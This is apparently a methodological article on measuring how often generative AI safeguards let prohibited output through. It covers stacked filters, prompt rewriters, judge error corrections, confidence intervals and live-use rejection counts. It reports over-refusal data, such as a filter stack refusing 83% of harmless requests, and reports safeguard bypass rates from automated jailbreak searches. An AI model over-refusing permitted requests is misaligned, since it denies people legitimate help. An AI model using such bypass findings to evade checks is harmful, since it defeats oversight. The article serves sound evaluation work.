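| Multiply the six separate pass rates | 14% |
| Count the requests that got past every safeguard in separate tests | 47% |
| Attack the assembled stack | 57% |
| Strongest safeguard by itself | 65% |

Multiplication understates the true rate by a factor of four. The count from separate tests is much closer but still ten points too low. On Llama 2, the corresponding rates were 1.3% predicted and 6.3% measured. The stack of six beat its strongest member, 65% to 57%, but none of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair.

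Luck probably explains a good part of the gap. A request drops out of the second row if the search happens to fail against any one of the six safeguards, even if it would have succeeded on another run. By the identity, two separate runs against no safeguards, each with a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only 67% of requests. Two filters that did nothing would therefore appear to reduce the success rate by seven points when tested separately. For the four pairs of real safeguards, separate tests understated the assembled result by seven to nine points.

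If luck is the main cause, the safeguards may not be interfering with one another much, but a figure built from separate tests is still too low. How far it falls short will vary. The models tested were small and old, and they faced an automated search that used detailed knowledge of the defences. The shortfall could be smaller for a commercial service with several strong filters.

### The cost in permitted requests

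Adding filters also increases over-refusal, and testing them separately understates that too. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless requests matched to the harmful ones. The unprotected Vicuna model refused 8% of them. With one safeguard at a time, the figure ranged from 8% to 39%, and 60% of the requests were refused with at least one of the safeguards. With all seven safeguards together, the system refused 83%, including 23 requests that had not been refused with any single safeguard. It also refused 398 of 400 other harmless requests from OR-Bench, a test set for over-refusal.

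The extra refusals happen because some safeguards do more than block. The instruction that encourages refusals changes how the model answers, and the voting component changes the prompt, so together they can cause a refusal that neither would cause alone.

Overlap between filters is bad when they miss the same violations, but good when they wrongly refuse the same harmless requests, since a user loses nothing more from a second refusal. Of the harmless requests, 60% were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards, compared with the 81% expected if the safeguards had refused independently. A filter that differs from the rest may therefore catch violations that the others miss, but also refuse harmless requests that they would have allowed.

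Older figures from a commercial image service show the trade-off on a smaller scale. The March 2025 addendum to the GPT-4o system card (OpenAI, 2025) uses two scores, both better when higher: *not_unsafe*, for avoiding prohibited output, and *not_overrefuse*, for avoiding wrong refusals. In one comparison, the stricter configuration raised *not_unsafe* from 0.955 to 0.971, meaning unsafe results fell from 4.5% to 2.9%. It also lowered *not_overrefuse* from 0.941 to 0.856, meaning over-refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%.

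The mix of requests determines how many people each change affects. A service might receive 1,000 prohibited and 99,000 permitted requests. If the first pair of rates applies to the prohibited requests and the second to the permitted ones, the stricter configuration would prevent 16 prohibited results and wrongly refuse 8,415 more permitted requests, over 500 for each result prevented. The real number of wrongful refusals would probably be lower, because test requests tend to be closer than ordinary ones to the boundary between permitted and prohibited content. A company might accept even that ratio for sexual images of children, but would be unlikely to accept it for cartoon violence.

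The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 show how often the filters stop prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke violations. They contain no over-refusal score, so readers can't tell how often the filters block permitted requests.

### Testing a prompt rewriter

A prompt rewriter can make a request harmless without rejecting it, so a count of blocked requests misses much of its effect and could easily favour the less safe of two models. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* describes Nano Banana Pro, a commercial image model, as using "implicit sanitization", in which the service modifies prompts to produce safer images. Seedream 4.5, another commercial image model, has a "block-or-leak" strategy, in which it either blocks the request or, when its filters fail, tends to deliver something highly toxic or disturbing. On the same benchmark, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream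 4.5's.

The most direct way to measure a rewriter is to run the same prompts through the whole service with the rewriter on and off, changing nothing else. The prompts should include both prohibited and permitted requests. In the table below, the right-hand column repeats the earlier invented example, and the other column adds a run without rewriting.

| Outcome of 1,000 prohibited requests | Rewriter off | Rewriter on |
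|---|---|---|
| Refused before generation | 600 | 600 |
| Rewritten into something harmless, and delivered | 0 | 250 |
| Generated, then blocked by the output check | 340 | 110 |
| Not rewritten, but harmless anyway | 45 | 30 |
| Bypass | 15 | 10 |
| *All rejections* | 940 | 710 |
| *Prohibited images that the output check missed* | 15 / 355 = 4.2% | 10 / 120 = 8.3% |

Turning the rewriter on cuts bypasses from 15 to 10, even though the service rejects 230 fewer prohibited requests and the output check misses twice as large a share of the images that reach it. The output check misses a larger share only because the rewriter has already dealt with many of the easier cases.

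#### Comparing prompt by prompt

The totals don't show the cases where rewriting does harm. Suppose three prompts produce a bypass in both runs, 12 only with the rewriter off, and seven only with it on. The rewriter may have prevented 12 bypasses and caused seven, and a tester should read those seven prompts individually.

A rewriter can cause a bypass in two main ways. It may add prohibited content while filling in details that the user left out. Or it may remove a cue that a later filter relies on, such as a politician's name, while the image model still draws a recognisable likeness. To find cases of the second kind, the tester runs the later prompt check on both the original and the rewritten prompt. If the check blocks the original but passes the rewritten version, and the image is prohibited, the rewriter has probably removed the cue. Giving the check both versions would be an obvious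 remedy.

The runs can also differ by chance, because an image model may produce a different image from the same prompt each time. An exact McNemar test, which uses only the prompts whose outcomes differ between runs, gives a first indication of whether chance could plausibly explain the result. With 19 such prompts, the test is equivalent to tossing a fair coin 19 times, which would give a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 in about 36% of trials. The apparent fall of a third in bypasses could therefore well be due to chance, and the tester needs more prompts. A second run with the rewriter off would also help, by showing how many outcomes change when the service stays the same. Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated searches against the unprotected model served the same purpose.

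#### Permitted requests and fidelity

For permitted requests, the tester should record wrong refusals, prohibited content in the result, and fidelity, meaning whether the image still shows what the user asked for. Raters should see two images in random order, one made with the rewriter and one without, without knowing which is which. They should also see the original request rather than the rewritten prompt, because an image can match the rewritten prompt perfectly and still lack something the user wanted.

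Rewriting prompts can reduce both over-refusal and fidelity. For example, a service might wrongly refuse 40 of 1,000 permitted requests with the rewriter off and 25 with it on, while the number of images that lose something important from the request rises from 20 to 60. The rewriter would then prevent 15 wrongful refusals but add 40 unfaithful images, and the share of requests rejected would reflect only the drop in refusals.

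#### When the rewriter is part of the model

Some current services have no separate rewriter to switch off. The nearest published comparison is OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 in instant mode and in thinking mode, which uses safe completions. Violating images caught by the filters made up 21.1% of all generated images in instant mode and 5.8% in thinking mode, while the share that got through hardly changed. Someone who looked only at violations caught would see a drop of nearly three quarters and might conclude that protection had weakened.

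This is not a clean on/off test, because thinking mode also adds reasoning, web search and other tools. It also doesn't measure fidelity, so a model that ignored the user's request altogether could get the same safety score as one that changed only the prohibited part. A developer could run a cleaner test by comparing versions of the model trained with and without safe completions.

### Did the model improve, or the filters?

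A bypass rate can fall from one version to the next because the model draws fewer prohibited images or because the filters catch more of them. The table below shows the outcomes of OpenAI's test prompts for Images 2.5. The last column gives a rough indication of how well the filters did, calculated as the blocked share divided by the sum of the blocked and presented shares.

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image presented | Blocked / (blocked + presented) |
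|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 (baseline) | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 93.4% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0%* | 21.9%* | 1.09% | 95.3% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4%* | 19.2%* | 1.41% | 93.2% |

Taken at face value, the ratios suggest that the two models improved for different reasons. For Sunburst, the share of prompts not ending in a safe image fell slightly, from 24.7% to 23.0%, and the filters missed 4.7% of those prompts, down from 6.6%. Most of its improvement would therefore come from the filters. For Flare, the filters did no better than before, so the whole improvement would come from the model producing more safe images.

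The definitions don't fully support that conclusion. OpenAI's "Unsafe Generation Blocked" column counts cases where the moderation stack blocked the prompt and the user saw no image, and some of those prompts might have led to harmless images. If the Images 2.0 filters had also blocked another five in every 100 prompts, all of which would have produced safe images, the ratio would have risen from 93.4% to 94.5% without preventing any bypasses. The April test of Images 2.0 is better evidence about the filters because its denominator was images that a judge had classified as violations.

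The asterisks mark differences from Images 2.0 with a p-value below 0.05 on an exact McNemar test. They appear beside the safe and blocked shares, but OpenAI notes that no difference in unsafe images presented meets the threshold, overall or in any category. The figures are therefore compatible with no real change in the bypass rate. OpenAI also did not adjust for the number of comparisons. There are 60, covering two models and three outcomes, overall and in each of nine categories. If nothing had changed, about three should reach the threshold by chance. Twelve did, so some of the shifts from blocked to safe are probably real.

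Percentages for small categories need particular caution. For extremism, the share of unsafe images presented fell from 2.56% to zero for both new models. All the percentages in that category are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, in which a single prompt is 2.56%.

The way the service avoids a bypass also differs by category. With Sunburst, the service blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts and returned a safe image for 10.4%, whereas it blocked only 9.2% of political prompts and returned a safe image for 90.4%. The ratio in the last column of the table is 99.4% for sexual prompts but 78.1% for prompts about wrongdoing. The overall ratio therefore depends on the mix of categories, just as the bypass rate does.

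A company could measure how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the filters by testing both generations of the model with both generations of the filters. If the bypass rate was 1.6% for the old model with the old filters, 1.5% for the new model with the old filters, and 1.1% for the old model with the new filters, most of the improvement would come from the filters. The company should use the same prompts and the same judge throughout, and publish the number of violating images as well as the number of blocks. It should also run permitted requests through all four combinations, in case the new filters lower the bypass rate by refusing more requests of every kind.

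## Judging outputs and stating the uncertainty

All the rates so far depend on a judge, and readers can't tell how accurate they are without the judge's error rate. In OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0, the judge found 27 violations that the filters would have missed. If the judge had wrongly flagged 27 harmless images, about 1.1% of the harmless ones, and the filters had rightly let them through, the true number of bypasses could be zero. The true number could also be well above 27, because the judge may have overlooked violations among the images it didn't flag.

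Chance adds a second kind of error, since a different set of prompts would have given a different count.

### Written criteria and human raters

Raters need a written rule that covers partial and useless answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges for text models, people scored responses from 1 (open refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. They ignored whether the content was correct, so malicious code that wouldn't run still counted. This approach makes sense for testing compliance, but less so for estimating harm.

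*EviSafe* (2026) used a sound procedure on a small scale. Two people independently labelled 200 outputs from eight areas of safety, without knowing which model produced each one or what the automated judge had decided. They then resolved their disagreements through discussion, a step called adjudication.

When violations are rare, raters can agree on most outputs without agreeing on the violations. Suppose two people each flag five of 100 outputs, and only two of the flagged outputs are the same. They agree on 94 outputs, but two people flagging five at random would agree on 90.5 on average. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

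κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

Careful raters can still disagree about what is harmful. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) had 637 people rate 1,000 pairs of prompts and images, and the raters' reliability score was only 0.24. The study deliberately used pairs that divided trained raters, so ordinary images would produce more agreement. The disagreement was partly systematic. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a white rater was 0.57, and the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55. Raters who apply a company's rule should differ less than people reporting their own reactions, but rules on hateful or sexual content still leave room for interpretation. Testers should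 therefore describe the raters and keep the individual votes.

### How accurate model judges are

Labelling every output by hand is expensive, so most testers use a model. Two figures describe its accuracy: sensitivity, the share of prohibited outputs that it flags, and specificity, the share of permitted outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. Four validation studies published enough detail to work out both:

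- *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) checked Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images, on which images were fully unsafe.
- *SARSteer* (2025) checked a language model that judged the responses of audio models.
- *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) checked GPT-5.4-mini on the responses of models that take images and text.
- *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checked a specialised classifier and three small language models on the same text responses.

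| Judge | Outputs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged by judge | Flagged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 328 | 94% | 82% | 26% | 10% |
| Judge for audio models | 500 | 98% | 86% | 45% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 72% | 86% | 39% | 43% |
| Specialised classifier | 596 | 97% | 84% | 53% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 596 | 6% | 99% | 3% | 45% |

With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the measured violation rate would have been 3%, whereas people found 45%. The other four judges wrongly flag 14% to 18% of harmless outputs. That may be tolerable when nearly half the outputs are violations, but at a bypass rate of 1%, false flags would far outnumber real bypasses.

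Image judges need to be validated separately from text judges. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), one judge agreed with experts on 95.6% of generated texts but only 79.9% of edited images when it assessed the output alone. Agreement with people also varies by classifier. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) ran three image classifiers on the same 400 pictures, and their agreement with people was 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2%.

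Using several judges can help. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five models matched the majority of three people on 92.2% of 500 responses, with a kappa of 0.82. But judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked three models which of two images expressed a value more strongly. The average kappa between models was 0.55, but the kappa between their majority and the human majority was only 0.15. This task is harder than spotting a violation, and the people didn't agree much among themselves (0.30).

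*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic results of these studies. Its four automated judges did little better than chance on 2,746 responses, half of which people had labelled harmful. The sample was unusually hard, though, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how many of the flagged responses were harmful, printing 78% beside a count that works out at 22%.

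Asking the same automated grader repeatedly removes only some of the error. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent identical text to their grader twice, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases, so they took the majority of five votes. A person who hadn't seen the verdicts still disagreed with the grader on 17 of 80 responses where all five votes agreed.

Best-of-k rates become more inflated as the number of attempts grows, because false alarms accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, a service that never produces harmful output would still appear to fail on 26% of prompts within ten attempts and 95% within 100. A person should therefore check the output behind each apparent failure.

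### When the judge gives no verdict

A model judge sometimes refuses to assess an output. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader refused only 3% of responses (240 of 8,003), but most of those were successful attacks. For the model with no safeguards, the grader gave no verdict on 28 of 300 attempts in the main search. The success rate would be 66% if all 28 were counted as safe and 75% if all were counted as harmful. A second grader from another developer judged every case, giving a rate of 74%.

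Counting the refusals as safe would have understated success by 7 to 9 points per defence. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights test for language models, had a similar problem when one judge's own safety filter blocked a disproportionate share of the violating cases. Testers should record a missing verdict as a separate outcome, publish the rate both with all missing verdicts counted as safe and with all counted as violations, and pass these cases to a person or a different judge.

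### One judge, two services

Using the same judge for two services does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both services have a true rate of 50% and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each service's outputs, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors. These figures imply that it flags 76% of violations and 16% of harmless outputs from the first service, but 90% and 30% from the second.

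Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one kind of safe answer from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each service. The same applies to two versions of one service, especially if the new version replaces refusals with safe completions, which may be harder to judge.

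### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge flags the violations it recognises and the harmless outputs it mistakes for violations:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the observed rate is 5%, sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.97. The estimated true rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87 = 2.3%. Among 10,000 outputs, that means 230 violations, of which the judge flags 207. It also flags 293 of the 9,770 harmless outputs, so more than half of its 500 flags are wrong.

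If the same judge flags 1% of outputs, the formula gives −2.3%, which is impossible. A judge with a specificity of 0.97 should flag 3% of outputs even if none are prohibited. In a large test, an observed rate of 1% shows that the judge's specificity on these outputs is about 0.99 or higher, so the 0.97 figure does not apply to them. Replacing the negative result with zero would hide the failed calibration and imply that none of the outputs were prohibited.

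*Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that when a judge flags nothing, the observed rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some outputs. The paper's judge, which monitored AI agents handling transactions, caught roughly a fifth of the problem patterns. With that sensitivity and no false alarms, an observed rate of 1% would mean a true rate of about 5%.

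The corrected rate also inherits the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive its variance:

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate in n test outputs and θ is the corrected rate. Specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ harmless outputs that people have labelled, and sensitivity q₁ from m₁ prohibited ones. In the 5% example, with 3,000 test outputs and a calibration set of 300 harmless and 100 prohibited outputs, the 95% interval around the corrected rate of 2.3% runs from zero to about 4.6%. The middle term, which reflects the uncertainty in specificity, accounts for 85% of the variance. Running more test prompts would therefore barely narrow the interval, but labelling 3,000 harmless outputs instead of 300 would narrow it to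 between 1.2% and 3.4%. Lee and colleagues also add a small-sample adjustment, which changes little here.

The denominator of the correction measures how well the judge separates the two kinds of output. When it is small, the correction magnifies any error in the calibration. Fiedler tested this on exam questions in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). For biology answers, one judge's denominator was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. Calibrating on one model and applying the result to both can reverse the apparent order of the two models, and in one of Fiedler's comparisons it did so with high apparent confidence.

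A company may only want to show that its bypass rate is below a fixed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test for this that accounts for the judge's estimated errors and sets a stricter threshold when people have labelled fewer outputs.

### Reviewing flagged and unflagged outputs

For low rates, it is usually better to have people review every flagged output and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers confirm 60. They then examine 1,000 of the 9,900 unflagged outputs and find two violations. The estimated total is

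60 + 9,900 × 2 / 1,000 = 80 violations, or 0.80%

With only two violations in the sample, the share of unflagged outputs that break the rules could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.72%. The overall rate is therefore between about 0.6% and 1.3%. This estimate required 1,100 human labels. It doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy, but it does assume that the human reviewers are reliable.

Reviewing only the flagged outputs would give 0.60%, which leaves out everything the judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates this way, multiplying them by the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are right).

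The flagged and unflagged samples also need to be weighted by their shares of all responses. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people labelled 100 responses that a judge had flagged and 100 that it hadn't, and found one false alarm and 13 missed violations. Without weighting, the judge's sensitivity is 99 / 112, or 88%. But if the judge flagged only 10% of all responses, each unflagged response in the sample would represent nine times as many responses as each flagged one, and the sensitivity would be 46%.

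NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance excludes tests of safeguards, but this advice applies to them equally well.

### Intervals and the rule of three

Even with a perfect judge, a count from a limited number of prompts is uncertain. The textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rates near zero, and with no failures its width is zero. The Wilson interval is a better choice:

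[ p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

OpenAI's 27 missed images out of 3,112 give a miss rate of 0.87%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60% to 1.26%. So even if the judge made no mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 0.60% or about twice that.

When a test finds no failures in n attempts, a simpler rule, the rule of three, puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 3/n. It comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of no failures at a true rate of p, to 5% and solving for p. No failures in 300 attempts puts the limit at about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts without a failure. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, the extremism rate of zero seems to rest on 39 prompts, which would put the upper limit at 7.4% by the exact equation.

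The upper limit is higher when the judge misses violations. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the upper limit after 300 attempts with nothing flagged is 3 / (300 × 0.90), or 1.1%. With a sensitivity of 0.20, it is 5%.

### Several outputs from one prompt

These formulas assume independent attempts. Several attempts at the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than the same number of attempts at different prompts. If there are m attempts per prompt and the correlation between them is ρ, the effective sample size is

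n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried each of 100 requests three times with no safeguards, and the correlation between runs was 0.62. The 300 attempts therefore gave about as much information as 134 independent ones. Their published interval of 69% to 79% around the 74% success rate is what 300 independent attempts would give. An interval for new requests of the same kind would be closer to 67% to 81%.

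When the number of attempts varies between prompts, testers can use a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on thousands of random resamples of the data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, so that related answers stay together. OpenAI's thinking-mode result, which covers 6,944 images from 3,112 prompts, likewise needs resampling by whole prompt, with all of each prompt's images.

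The choice of judge adds uncertainty that an ordinary confidence interval leaves out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models classify 141 responses under different instructions and levels of randomness. Disagreement between judges over particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, and the wording of the instructions for less than 5%. The usual standard error was 43% too small, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 80% of the time. Averaging over several judges reduces this error but does not reduce errors that all the judges share.

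### Comparing two versions

Pairing results by prompt works for two versions of a service just as it does for a rewriter, and it also yields an interval for the change. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test of the voting component, 43 of 300 matched attempts succeeded only without the component and 15 only with it. If b and c are these two counts, the difference is (b − c)/n, or 9.3 percentage points, and its standard error is

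√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 2.5 points

The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.2 points. Without pairing, the standard error would be 3.7 points, so pairing reduced the uncertainty more than doubling the number of attempts would have. The interval is probably still a little too narrow, because each request appears three times.

The tester should calculate the necessary sample size before the test. Without pairing, an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level takes about

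7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts per version:

| Change in the true rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 430 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% to 0.9% | 148,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 |

OpenAI's September test found no significant difference between the failure rates of Images 2.0 (1.64%) and Sunburst (1.09%). Reliably detecting a change of that size takes about 7,000 prompts if failures in the two versions are unrelated. If both versions are tested on the same prompts, and the new one fixes some failures and introduces none, it could take as few as 1,400. The April set had 3,112 prompts, so a test of similar size could well have missed a real improvement.

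### Signs of a badly judged or undersized test

Readers can spot several problems without access to the underlying data:

- **Error rates with the wrong denominator.** *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) gives its judge a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but both are shares of all 270 responses. The judge actually missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones.
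- **A bypass rate below the judge's false alarm rate,** with no human review of the flagged outputs.
- **Borrowed calibration.** The judge's error rates come from another service, another language or an older version.
- **Outcomes that don't add up to the number of prompts.** The tester may have dropped refusals by the judge, time-outs or undecided cases.
- **Percentages without counts,** which can hide the fact that a large change in a small category came from a single prompt.
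- **One striking result picked from many.** *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, adjusts for every comparison made, including those that a tester might prefer not to report.
- **"No significant difference" presented as "no difference".** An interval from a fall of two points to a rise of two points is no evidence that a bypass rate of 1% has stayed the same.

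## Rejection shares and other figures from live use

Testers choose their own prompts, so even a carefully judged test can't show how much prohibited content reaches people in ordinary use. For that, a company has to look at its live traffic. It can count every request its filters refused, but it has no matching list of bypasses, because the filters missed them.

### What a company can count

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the company's ways of finding violations. Automated systems include classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. Users also send in reports, and human reviewers examine some of the flagged content. A company with systems like these can produce several counts, all of which depend on more than the bypass rate:

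| Count | What else changes it |
|---|---|
| Rejections, by stage and category | The number of prohibited requests, over-refusal, and which filter acts first |
| Accounts with repeated violations | The persistence of a few users, and how many accounts each one has |
| User reports | Whether anyone has a reason to complain |
| Violations detected later | How hard the company looks, and with what tools |

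If a user tries 30 wordings of a request and only the last succeeds, the company records 29 rejections and perhaps a repeat offender, but not the bypass. User reports are unlikely to reveal it either. Someone who asked for a prohibited picture and received it has no reason to report it, so most complaints will come from people who see the picture later, if anyone does.

### A higher rejection share from a worse filter

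Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests in a month, and 2% of them are prohibited. The filters catch 90% of the prohibited requests and wrongly block 1% of the permitted ones. The next month, 4% of requests are prohibited and the filters catch only 80% of them. For simplicity, assume that every prohibited request that gets through ends in a bypass.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
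| Prohibited requests | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Prohibited requests caught | 18,000 | 32,000 |
| Permitted requests wrongly blocked | 9,800 | 9,600 |
| **Rejection share** | **2.78%** | **4.16%** |
| Prohibited requests that get through | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Bypass rate | 10% | 20% |
| Violation prevalence | 0.21% | 0.83% |

The company could truthfully announce that it blocked about 50% more requests in the second month, even though it also delivered four times as much prohibited content.

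The rejection share can't reveal this because it combines three unknown quantities:

rejection share = πs + (1 − π)f

Here π is the prohibited share of requests, s is the share of those that the filters catch, and f is the over-refusal rate. Many combinations of these values give the same rejection share. For example, a share of 2.78% could come from a service where 2.78% of requests were prohibited and the filters blocked only those, or from one that caught none of its 20,000 prohibited requests and wrongly blocked 2.84% of the permitted ones.

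The rejection share also changes when the company changes its rules. Anthropic launched its text model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company expected many false positives but considered the possible misuse too dangerous to block less. Relaxing such a rule would lower the share even if the number of dangerous requests stayed the same.

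The mix of requests matters just as much. According to an early Anthropic figure reported by Tech Jacks Solutions, Fable 5's classifier intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In outside tests described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the model refused about 35% of tasks on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, and the testing company Vals AI found that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These high figures mostly reflect the tests' subject matter, since the tests weren't samples of misuse.

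Fable 5 also shows why companies need to define "rejection". Anthropic passes many blocked requests to a less capable model, which may answer them, and blocks others outright. A company that counts only outright blocks will report a much lower share than one that also counts these "fallbacks". The share also depends on whether the company counts sessions or requests, since a session with ten blocked requests could count as one rejection or ten.

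### Published counts of refused requests

OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT had rejected over 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the US election of November 2024. Meta's *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) reported that the company's Imagine generator had rejected 590,000 requests for images of the same five people over the same period.

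These counts show that the filters were operating and that many people, or a smaller number of persistent ones, asked for such pictures. They don't show how many the services delivered. Meta's higher figure could reflect more users, more retries or a broader filter, so it isn't evidence that Imagine was better protected. Not all the refused requests were attempts at deception. OpenAI's safeguards blocked images of real people in general, which would have included a harmless birthday card showing the president.

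OpenAI's 2023 test of DALL·E 3 is a poor basis for estimating the missing number of delivered pictures. In that test, the service refused about 90 prompts for every one that produced a public figure. At that ratio, 250,000 refusals before the election would imply about 2,800 delivered pictures, but there is no good reason to expect the ratio to hold a year later, with different filters and with users who could try again after a refusal. Even an estimated count of delivered pictures of the five politicians would have been far more informative than the number of refusals.

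### Bans and reports to authorities

Counts of enforcement actions are a less direct measure of bypasses. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 690,000 in the first half (Anthropic, 2025). The bans cover breaches of several policies, including the rules on which countries may use the service, so many may be unrelated to prohibited content. In the second half, users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number appealed. That isn't the error rate for all bans, because few banned users appealed.

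Over the same two periods, the number of items that Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, rose from 613 to 5,005. In the first period, Anthropic described its method as hash-matching, which finds known abuse images. By the second, it had added classifiers, which can also recognise new ones. Better detection therefore probably explains at least some of the eightfold rise. These systems also check material that users upload, so a detection doesn't mean that Claude produced anything prohibited.

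Other companies' counts raise similar problems. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, but not the number of requests or uploads checked. In a letter to the US Senate, Fernández (2026), a government affairs executive at the AI company xAI, wrote that the company made over 135,000 reports in 2025 and over 127,000 in 2026 up to April 22. The daily rate had roughly tripled, but this could reflect more abuse, more users or more thorough reporting.

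The reports also vary in quality. US law requires online services to report suspected child exploitation. NCMEC identified deficiencies in the reports of eight large companies, including xAI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that, according to NCMEC, missing information made more than 90% of xAI's reports useless. Fernández replied that xAI had resubmitted reports for 28,255 users and added the missing details to every report in 2026.

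OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that if the company removes a piece of content and closes the account, it counts two actions. It also counts warnings to users as suspensions. Using the number of actions as the number of violations would therefore give too high a figure, and using it as the number of bypasses would also wrongly equate violations with bypasses.

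OpenAI also made over 200 referrals to law enforcement about possible violence in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no number of users or conversations. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to particular metrics.

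### How social platforms measure prevalence

Social media companies faced this problem earlier. Counts of removed posts didn't measure how much prohibited material people still saw, so some platforms began to estimate the prevalence of violations from samples.

YouTube's version is the violative view rate, the share of video views that go to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers, and combines their decisions into an estimate. Sampling views weights each video by its number of views. *YouTube's VVR Methodology*, a statistical assessment by Analysis Group that Google commissioned, explains that a random sample can give an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average, though any single estimate may be off by chance. Analysis Group worked from detailed descriptions of the calculations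 rather than the code.

In late 2017, 0.63% to 0.72% of YouTube views were of prohibited videos, according to the NZ Herald. The company did not publish the total number of views, but at 0.7%, every billion views would include seven million of prohibited videos.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives more recent figures, also as ranges. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025, which Meta attributes to adjustments in its detection technology. Over the same quarter, the figure for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta thinks such content did not actually become more common, because improvements to its reviewers' training and procedures had changed how they labelled the samples.

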